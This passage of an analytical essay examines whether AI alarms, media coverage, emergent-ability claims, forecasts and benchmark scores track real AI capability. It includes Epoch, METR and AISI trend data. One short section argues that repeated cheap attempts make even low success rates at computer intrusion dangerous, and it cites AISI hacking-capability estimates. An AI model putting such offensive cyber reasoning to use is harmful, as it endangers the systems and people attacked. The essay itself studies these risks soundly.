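The alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 were more accurate about where the technology was heading than about the models themselves. OpenAI's researchers had seen that larger models did better, so they judged GPT-2 with its successors in mind, as Clark admits. This suggests a rough rule for readers. When people close to the technology call a model dangerous, readers should take the claim that some later model will have the dangerous ability more seriously than the claim that this one will soon do damage. But the rule rests on only two cases, and progress between 2019 and 2026 was unusually fast. If the field had stalled, warnings based on expected progress would have been false alarms.

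LaMDA does not fit that pattern. Other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, measure how many readers it fooled and argue about the numbers, but Lemoine based his claim that LaMDA was sentient on a transcript and his own conviction.

### When to keep score

Whether these alarms seem right depends on when they are judged, as with the atomic alarms before 1938. In November 2019 the GPT-2 alarm looked false, because OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. By June 2024 Clark said that everything on the list had happened. Defenders of any alarm can therefore ask for more time, while critics can choose an early date to judge it.

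The objection has limited force when the claim is about a particular system. GPT-2 has not become more capable since 2019, although people may find new ways to use it. Anyone has been able to download it for seven years, which is long enough to test the claim that it was too dangerous to release, and the claim has turned out to be wrong.

A claim about a whole technology needs a deadline. "People will use language models for spam" was almost bound to come true eventually, so being right about it earns little credit. Adding "at scale within two years" would have made it a real prediction, though probably a wrong one. Clark himself concluded that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record on the timing, scale and severity of harms. He thinks this should count against building strict policies on one imagined future. The opposing concern is that warnings are useful only if they come before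 the harm. Acting early on GPT-2 meant only a few months' delay, whereas a worldwide halt to AI development would be a much greater sacrifice.

Even a long period without a rare catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 1% chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity, a disaster most people would survive to observe, and another gives it a 0.01% chance. A reader who starts out thinking each equally likely to be right should, after three and a half years without such a disaster, think there is a 51% chance that the lower estimate is right. After fifty years without one, that would rise to only 62%. The years since the 2023 statements have shown a great deal about what AI can do, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the signers were right to fear extinction.

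The strength of the sceptics' case also depends on the date at which it is judged. "Nothing special" was a defensible description of GPT-2 in the week it appeared, and nine months later the academics who said it could have cited OpenAI's uneventful monitoring as proof. Three years after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on a descendant of GPT-2.

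## Whether media attention rises and falls with capability

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million users within days. Online news coverage did not really pick up until January and February 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Around that time, BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. ChatGPT could do roughly the same things in February as in December, so the extra coverage probably came more from these announcements than from any new ability.

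### What connects coverage to capability, and what doesn't

A new AI ability can make news when reporters try a newly released model, or when users discover what the model can do and tell other people. Both should produce more coverage when the ability is real, because reporters and users have less to talk about when a model does nothing new. If these were the only reasons for coverage, a burst of AI news would be good evidence that AI had improved.

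But companies can also make news by issuing press releases, whether or not their products work well. In 2018 researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined British coverage of AI. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes from this and similar research that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. The British figures show who prompts the stories but not whether the stories are true, because the 60% also includes articles about products that work.

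*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) sorted 3,560 articles from 13 Brazilian outlets by topic. The largest group, 1,089 articles, was about AI at work, and another 632 were about new products and how to use them. Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 didn't make any model more capable, but it accounted for 143 articles, compared with 86 about AI in health care.

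Famous people can generate coverage in the same way. Bareis traced 17 prominent figures who commented on chatbots and found that they tended to refer to one another as rivals, visionaries or companions. Most were heads of technology companies, investors or well-known thinkers. Each remark gives reporters something new to quote, even if nobody has run a new test.

Competition for readers also affects AI coverage. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, told Columbia Journalism Review that falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic helped explain the "breathless" tone. News outlets also repeat one another. The most common four-word phrase in the Brazilian articles was "The New York Times", with 119 mentions. Some were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but others credited it as the source of a story. A worldwide count of AI articles will therefore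 include some stories many times.

A technology can get heavy coverage for reasons unrelated to what it can do, as cryptocurrency did. Six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much airtime as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin's price peaked. Cryptocurrency coverage was higher still after the exchange FTX collapsed. Both the boom and the collapse were newsworthy, but neither tested the technology.

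### The hype cycle and its tests

People who think AI is overhyped often place it at a particular point on the "hype cycle", a chart that the research firm Gartner first published in 1995. In the chart, an initial trigger raises expectations of a new technology to a "peak of inflated expectations", and then they fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and end on a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner estimates that the cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies drop out before the end.

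When people have checked this curve against real technologies, it has fit poorly. If most technologies did follow it, a burst of excitement would mean that people expected too much now and that the technology would prove useful a few years later.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas), they also compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, found that Gartner's own records did not fit the model well. The papers are not fully independent tests, because Steinert worked on both and both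 relied on Gartner's material.

In 2016, the technology investor Michael Mullany could find no review of how Gartner's old charts had turned out, so he wrote one. Machine Learning Times carries the opening, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), in which he looks back at the first chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had become so common that people no longer remarked on it. "Emergent computing" had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

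In August 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work with Gartner's data and calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If recovery means widespread use, the two estimates together imply roughly this:

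| What happens | Out of 100 technologies |
|---|---|
| Falls into the trough, then recovers | 20 |
| Falls into the trough and stays there | 30 |
| Never falls into the trough | 50 |

On these figures, about half of the technologies never have the slump that the curve predicts. Many came into wide use without one, according to The Economist. A slump is also a poor predictor of what comes next, because 40% of the technologies that have one recover.

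Even these estimates depend partly on Gartner's judgment, because Gartner decides where each technology goes on its chart. They also concern adoption, which is closer to significance than to capability. A technology can do everything its makers promised and still have few buyers because a cheaper product meets the same need.

The same month, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was past the peak of inflated expectations, because businesses were turning from excitement about the models to uses that would earn a return. This may have described the mood in business fairly, but it would have been a bad mistake to conclude that AI's abilities had levelled off. The models kept improving, and just over two years later Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses they had found in working encryption.

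### Booms and slumps in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) provides the longest record of AI coverage. They collected more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes or fears it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

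The share fell from the start of the 1987 AI winter, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Capability cannot have followed the same path, because a program that worked in 1986 would still have worked in 1995. Progress may slow for a while, but the field seldom loses an ability it has already demonstrated.

The newspaper gave AI more attention in the late 1980s, when machines could do less, than in the mid-1990s. In 1986 it reported that a new kind of fast computing might be the key to AI, and conceivably to controlling President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles. By 1988 it was reporting that the AI industry had failed to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like a human. Complaints about lack of progress were more common that year than in any other. Two years after coverage reached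 its low, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Relying on press coverage would have made a reader too hopeful about AI before the slump and too dismissive of it near the slump's end.

The rise from 2009 is harder to interpret. Fast and Horvitz say its cause is unclear but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar. The revival was a change in capability, since neural networks are the technique behind today's language models. At the meeting, computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI, including whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind it. If the story helped start the rise, some of the coverage was a result of alarm and is not separate evidence that the alarm was justified.

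The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. This may well be a real trend, but it is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of three workers said it expressed the fear. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the concern.

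Counts of media coverage also depend on the search words. Fast and Horvitz searched the newspaper's article summaries from 1956, when researchers founded the field, to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, but in the 1950s "robot" often meant a missile, as in "the almost human robot of the skies". A rise in articles about "AI" can therefore reflect a change in vocabulary as well as in technology.

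### Coverage after ChatGPT

AI news rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which examined 5,846 articles. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch, and found that novelty drove an early surge in attention, which then stabilized.

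Stronger models kept appearing during those two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, so coverage was not following the level of capability. It might still have been following the speed of improvement, because news is mostly about what has changed, and a technology that improves steadily could produce a steady amount of news. If so, flat coverage means that AI is still improving, and only a fall in coverage would suggest that it had slowed down. This could explain the slump after 1987 if progress slowed then, but a loss of interest among journalists would explain it equally well, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from a count of articles.

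The tone of coverage is no easier to interpret. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles linked AI more closely with danger and more often mentioned "AI risks" without specifying them. Fabrizio Gilardi, who ran the headline experiments with Emma Hoes, analysed news about generative AI with four other researchers. They found that AI news surged in 2023, that 46% of the articles on generative AI were negative, and that positive coverage declined (summarised in the Hertie School's *Understanding the effect of narratives about generative AI*, 2024).

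In Chile the change went the other way. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* examined 1,466 news items and found that the tone moved from concern before ChatGPT to optimism afterwards. Chilean and English-speaking journalists were writing about the same chatbot, so its abilities alone cannot explain why the English-language press became gloomier while the Chilean press became more optimistic.

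*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted articles from 27 countries about AI's risks and found that about half concerned risks to society, while 7% concerned existential risk. Outlets on the political fringes, left and right, reported more on AI's risks than centrist outlets did. How alarmed the media seem will therefore depend a good deal on which outlets a reader follows.

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found less exaggeration than the British research would suggest. In 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, journalists mostly wrote cautiously and focused on everyday uses and present effects. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, which counts slightly against the view that companies sell AI through fear.

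### A forum that followed the technology

Specialists may respond to capability more directly than newspapers do. LessWrong is an online forum where people have debated the dangers of AI for more than a decade. Researchers compared 884 of its posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before ChatGPT's launch and the year after. They distinguished abstract risks, such as a future superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, from tangible ones, such as criminals using current systems to write malicious software. The discussion shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and did so again, to a lesser extent, after GPT-4. Most people who posted wrote about both kinds of risk, so the shift did not come from the forum splitting into camps.

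This looks like a community adjusting its fears to what the systems could do, but the measurement may have exaggerated the shift. The researchers used a program that compared each post with sample sentences, and one of the samples for tangible risk mentioned ChatGPT by name. The program may therefore have counted some posts written after ChatGPT's release as more tangible simply because they named it. Even if the whole shift was real, it shows a change in which dangers people discussed, not in how alarmed they were.

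### Different fears about the same models

Concern about AI was widespread in the United States by the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers are better evidence about the public than about AI. Most people have never seen a frontier model tested, so much of what they know about its most dangerous abilities comes from the news. Hernandes and Corsi found that the share of news stories mentioning AI in Brazil and the United States closely tracked Google searches for it, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. They point out that this is expected, because news coverage and public interest influence each other.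 When a newspaper cites public concern as a reason to take a danger seriously, its own reporting may have partly caused that concern.

Comparing countries helps separate concern from capability, because the leading models are available in many countries at about the same time. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Press coverage differs in a similar way. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a large study of headlines found that outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively more often, in about 24% of cases, while outlets in poorer countries emphasized innovation more.

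People in different countries have the same models but aren't equally worried about them, so something other than capability must explain much of the difference, perhaps how many office jobs a country has to lose or how far its people trust the companies and their government. But capability could still explain why concern changes over time. If Americans and Indonesians both became more worried each time a much stronger model appeared, that would suggest concern responds to capability, even though Americans were more worried to begin with. A single survey can't show whether this happens. Researchers would need to ask the same questions in the same countries before and after several releases.

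### How to test the connection

A proper test would compare monthly counts of AI articles with a measure of capability. The European Commission's research service has already counted 293,729 mainstream European articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025 (JRC, 2025). The measure of capability could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Simply plotting the two lines together would prove very little. Both have gone up since 2022, and any two things that rise over the same years will be correlated, even if neither has any effect on the other. It would be better to ask whether coverage grows more in the months around large gains in capability than in other months:

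change in coverage = a + b₀ × gain this month + b₁ × gain last month + … + b₆ × gain six months ago + c × launches + d × investment + unexplained change

Here a is the usual monthly change in coverage when nothing else happens. Each b is the extra coverage that comes with a one-point gain in capability after a given delay. The model includes delays because ChatGPT's coverage took about two months to build up. The terms c and d account for the coverage that product launches and large investments generate on their own. If the b terms together were clearly above zero, a surge in coverage would be evidence of a gain in capability. If they were near zero, coverage would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it would be little evidence either way.

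Launches are the hardest part. The public usually learns of a new ability because a company launches a product, so allowing for launches could remove the very effect the researcher is looking for. One way round this is to compare launches with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average launch produced this many articles in its first month:

| | Small gain in capability | Large gain in capability |
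|---|---|---|
| Little promotion | 200 articles | 300 articles |
| Heavy promotion | 2,000 articles | 2,100 articles |

In this example, larger gains get more coverage, but promotion has a far larger effect. A reader who saw 2,000 articles about a new model could be fairly sure that its maker had promoted it heavily, but could tell almost nothing about how much better the model was.

The researcher should also check whether coverage rises before capability does. If it does, reporters may have heard from insiders about unreleased models, which would make coverage a useful early sign of capability. But publicity may instead have attracted investors, whose money then paid for the computing power to build better models. In that case hype would have helped create the capability, and the early coverage would have proved right even if nobody had known that better models were coming.

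Nobody appears to have published a test of whether media attention rises and falls with AI capability. Fast and Horvitz had thirty years of coverage but no measure of capability to compare it with. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals, but their aim was to learn how people make sense of AI. The nearest attempt compared the tone of American news, rather than its volume, just before and after the releases of several GPT models. It found a significant change only for GPT-3, when coverage became more negative.

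Even a well-designed test might not give a firm answer yet. Only 48 months passed between ChatGPT's launch and the end of November 2026, and the researcher has to estimate ten numbers in the equation from them. Adding newspapers from more countries would not help much, because the same models usually reached those countries at about the same time. Going back to the 1980s would add another boom and slump, but the systems of that time would have scored close to zero on today's benchmarks. The researcher would first need a different way to measure their capability.

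## Whether surprising gains in capability are real

People who think alarm about AI is justified often point to test scores that rose faster than anyone expected. But a gain is surprising only relative to what was expected. When a researcher such as Stephanie Chan says that progress keeps surprising her, readers cannot tell whether progress was very fast or her expectations were very low without seeing her earlier predictions. Memories of past expectations don't help much, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming. A surprise is therefore worth counting only if the forecaster wrote down a number and a date beforehand.

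A surprising test result may not reflect a real gain in capability. When a score doubles, the model may have improved, but the testers may also have changed how they mark the answers, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. AI researchers have argued for years about whether the marking method alone could explain the most striking jumps.

### Abilities that seemed to appear all at once

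*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This was worrying because a company might train a larger model and find that it could do something dangerous that no earlier test had revealed.

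The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. When they replotted the same kinds of results using measures that give credit for partial progress, most of the jumps became smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Their point is easy to see with a problem that takes ten steps, where the marker gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, then:

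chance that the whole answer is right = p¹⁰

| Accuracy on each step | Ten-step answer wholly right | Fifty-step answer wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 70% | 3% | Almost never |
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step problem rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of correct steps rises modestly, from 8 to 9.5, but the share of problems it gets entirely right rises from 11% to 60%. The effect is stronger on longer problems. Someone who tested a series of models only on fifty-step problems would see repeated failure and then sudden success, which they could have predicted by marking the individual steps.

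Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model may notice and correct a mistake, or one early mistake may ruin everything that follows. But the arithmetic shows how steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

### What later work concluded

Marking probably doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at successive stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Instead of comparing the models by size, they compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as it learns. They also marked the answers in three ways:

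- Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, which gives no credit for a near miss.
- The second measure is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.
- The Brier score takes the gap between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), squares the gaps and adds them up. With four options, a model that spreads its bets evenly scores 0.75, and one that is certain of the right answer scores 0.

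All three measures improved considerably once the loss dropped below a certain level. If marking were the whole explanation, the jump should have disappeared under the second and third.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes something similar in much smaller models. Several continuous measures of a model's output, including vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same point. All-or-nothing marking can't have caused these changes, but a small model suddenly getting better at forming words is very different from a large one suddenly learning to break into computers.

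Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on both what it takes to master the task and the mathematical form of the measure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates capability from intelligence, and notes that a calculator has plenty of capability. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these gains as contested.

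Both sides agreed that large models could do the tasks. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued only that the suddenness of the gains might be a mirage, so it would be a mistake to cite their work as evidence that the abilities were fake.

A jump in scores that comes from how a test is marked can still matter a great deal in use, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong step may not run at all. If a model produces a working program 11% of the time, a customer needs about nine attempts on average to get one. At 60%, the customer needs fewer than two, which could make the model good enough to sell as a product.

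For some dangerous uses, an 11% success rate may already be enough. Someone breaking into a computer can see immediately whether an attack worked, and try again if it didn't. Twenty independent attempts with an 11% chance each would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. So the danger could arrive well before the published score jumps, at least where failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them.

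### How recorded forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast the answers to 172 questions about events connected with threats to humanity. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The forecasters had given low odds to what happened in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

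| What AI systems achieved by 2025 | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

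An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single row of the table would prove little. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent. The same general progress in language models led to all four, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss every time.

These forecasters were too doubtful about AI but too hopeful about green technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

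Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. But later forecasts showed that extending the trend has often worked well for AI too.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 members. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast AI's best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI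 Research*.

That miss was less dramatic than it looks, because the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. The increase from three problems to five is real, but it hardly amounts to five years of progress.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a broader measure, the length of software task that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, estimates this length, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters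 Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

Extending the trend would have produced a much higher forecast than the experts' 3.4 hours. METR's results since late 2024 imply that task length doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April would become about 6 hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast implied that the doubling time would lengthen to about seven months. They had reason to expect a slowdown, since exponential growth has to end sometime, but growth didn't slow when they expected.

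The largest recorded forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this estimate with what happened in September 2026, when AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem about the equations that describe fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. The institute's panel was closer in 2025, when its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

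Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, acknowledges his own mistakes. He had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% that September. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had foreseen the progress in mathematics, though Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

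Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months usually took between six and eighteen. If he is right, a reader who dismissed their forecasts of capability as hype would have done worse than one who believed them and allowed for some delay. However, Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result favors a view he already held, since in 2025 he had published an argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

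Some forecasts were close, and a few were too high. The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that by the end of 2025, the length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in the corrected model. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation was behind. Epoch AI found that people who answered a separate survey about 2025 mostly came fairly close on benchmarks, though they were about 20 points too low on a hacking test called Cybench. They did worse on revenue, predicting only about half of the leading AI companies' combined total, according to the AI Futures Project.

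Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So far, then, people have underestimated what AI can do but not how much it would change the economy.

Someone who predicted the Olympiad medal has earned some trust about the next benchmark, but that is no reason to prefer their estimate of the chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the institute compared each person's accuracy on the short-run questions with the risks they gave for 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

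### How fast AI is improving now

On the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had improved by about 6 points a year.

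Claude Fable 5 set a record score of about 162 in June 2026. At the trend of 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter reported a score of 174 for the new model, which was about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it the same month.

Some of those six points may be measurement error. Epoch's margin of error for Claude Fable 5 was about three points in either direction. Scores for the same model also change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but the November newsletter listed it at 169. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher.

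The November scores could mark the start of a faster trend or reflect just two very good models. There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. Both measures show an acceleration, though its size and date differ between them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, shows an even larger gain. In early 2025 its makers, Phan and colleagues, reported that the best model got 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

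The comparison isn't quite fair. The makers had tested each question on the leading models of the time and thrown out any the models could answer, so the first scores were low by design. Claude Fable 5.2 was also allowed to use tools. I still expect most of the 66-point gain to be real.

In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on a refined, 1,000-question version of the exam.

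Estimates for hacking have changed fastest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. That November the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

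A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over a year. The table also includes an estimate by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported, and one that AISI calculated from METR's results.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
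| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The agreement between the last three rows is reassuring, because different organisations chose the tasks. AISI's February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out of the calculation. The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, because AISI has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it timed few people on them.

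The newest models also solved nearly all of those six, so AISI can no longer tell how far ahead of the trend these models are. It already limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a length. The published figures therefore understate what the models can do, but AISI cautions that the figures don't show how well the models would do against real systems with people defending them.

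### When the score improves more than the model

SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most watched measures of AI coding. It gives a model real bugs from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

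These two faults push the score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 problems, 50 have tests that accept only the original programmer's repair. A model that can solve 60% of the problems, and has seen none of them, passes 60% of the 450 with sound tests, which is 270, or 54% of the benchmark. A second model has the same skill, but its training data included 100 of the problems, 10 of them with faulty tests. It reproduces the original repairs and passes all 100. It also passes 60% of the other 360 problems with sound tests, which is 216, for a total of 316, or 63%. The company could report a nine-point gain even though the second model is no better at programming.

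The problem gets worse as scores rise. On this imaginary benchmark, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems would get 90%, so a model that scored 95% would have to be remembering some of the answers. Near the top, a higher score can be a sign of leakage rather than skill. METR and others have measured rapid gains on different tasks, so this doesn't mean that AI coding has stalled.

Comparisons with people can also go out of date. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in February 2026 expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had more or less happened. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in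 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts from an earlier point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

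A real gain on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is one employer's judgment of its own tasks, but Epoch had no reason to make its index look like a poor guide to useful work.

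### Proofs that a computer has checked

Companies cannot inflate mathematical results that a computer has checked. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes every step of a proof in a form the computer can read, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, however persuasive the writing. If the problem was previously unsolved, the training data also could not have contained a solution.

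In late 2026 AI models produced several such results. One concerned multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices, which computers do constantly. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method that needs only about n^2.25 operations, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so a model that only repeated what experts believed would have given the wrong answer. Andreas Maier describes the proof, including the formalisation of the exponent in Lean, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

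Ten days later, an internal OpenAI model answered a question in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch without tearing. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. The model showed that the answer is no, by constructing spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

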